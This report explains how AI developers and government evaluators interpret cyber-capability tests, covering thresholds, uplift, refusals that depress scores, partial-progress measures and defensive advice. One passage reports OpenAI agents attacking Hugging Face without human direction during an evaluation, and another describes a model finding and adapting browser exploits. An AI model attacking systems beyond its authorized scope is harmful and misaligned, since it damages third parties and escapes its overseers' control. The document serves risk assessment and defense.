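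These results alone don't show how much harm to expect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment also has to consider whether attackers adopt a model for a given purpose and what they could achieve with it. An agent that fails to break into a practice site may still save criminals a lot of time on one tedious part of an attack, and one that succeeds may offer them little they want.

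Attacks outside tests have shown that unaided agents can do real damage. PBS reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing them. The agents had been running a cyber evaluation.

### How developers treat failed tests

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and a model's failure on a test can count as evidence that it is below a threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's thresholds, Google considers the risk acceptable for further development and release.

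Google's cyber threshold is about uplift, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold is about what a model can do by itself. A model reaches Google's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. It can reach OpenAI's either by discovering and exploiting new flaws without a human directing each stage, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal.

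A failed unaided attack is therefore direct evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold but only indirect evidence about Google's. In its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google describes estimating the cost of each step in several major attacks and asking how far AI could reduce it. By that method, a model that cannot complete an attack may still matter if it greatly reduces the cost of one expensive step.

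Google also tries to compensate for tests that understate a model's ability. It gives the model suitable tools and extra computing power, and it sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the actual capability level. Google acknowledges in its framework that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in its own assessments, so its tests need to be conservative. It does not publish a number for the safety margin, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is large enough.

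OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what its models can do. In August 2026, before testing was complete, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. The company reversed the usual burden of proof by acting on that possibility without waiting for a successful attack.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's experts supervised these tests for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. The first successful browser attack took 29 hours, and the experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. The model adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. If the experts had started with the public version and set a 30-hour limit, they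 might have recorded a failure.

OpenAI classified the model as Critical despite its failures on Irregular's hardest tests, because its successes in OpenAI's own tests outweighed them. Giving the successes more weight is sensible, since even many failed attempts can't rule out an attack that a single verified success would prove possible.

Refusals also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success so that a cautious model does not look incapable. On one set of laboratory questions, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. The adjusted score may be too high, because the model might have answered some of the questions it refused wrongly if it had tried.

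A similar gap can appear in cyber tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because safeguards detected the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing attacks. Fable 5's low score helps in judging the product customers receive, but it doesn't measure what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards.

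Government evaluators also measure partial progress. *Frontier AI Powers Offensive Cyber Ops at Scale*, an online summary, reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute before March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 18 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. No model finished all 32 in those tests. The simulation was probably The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in April. A score that counted only complete attacks would have stayed at zero until then, hiding how close the models were getting.

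Thresholds based on harm also have to account for defense. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, notes that companies must consider how their models benefit defenders, because many of the same skills serve both sides. Better tests of how much AI helps people would make it easier to judge both the harm and the benefit. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report this uplift, and that researchers focus on the difficult steps where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

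Trials with people are much slower than automated tests. RAND's trial, published in May 2026, used models from August 2025 or earlier. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems. They document solutions including shared libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions, which could make trials easier to repeat when new models arrive.

### Inputs that agents overlook

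The cookie challenge suggests that people who run websites can't assume an input is safe just because agents tend not to try it. The same model overlooked the flaw with one scaffold and found it almost at once with another.

A test that finds nothing in a cookie or header may therefore mean only that the tester didn't look there. *Beyond Automation* gives an idea of how much one tester can miss. It confirmed 128 different findings across all 40 participants and the model working alone. The participants without a model found 62 between them, and those with one found 104. The model alone found 22, so an owner who relied only on its report would have learned of about one finding in six. The published totals imply that all 40 participants missed eight of those 22.

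Partial repairs also leave more risk than they used to. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if the owner does not fully clean up after a break-in, agents may be able to exploit whatever the earlier attacker left behind. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as quoted in the wiki page *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, advises defenders to assume that some attackers already have capable AI tools.

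Prepared statements protect against SQL injection in the same way whether the data arrives in a form, a URL or a cookie, so defenders don't have to guess where an attacker will look.
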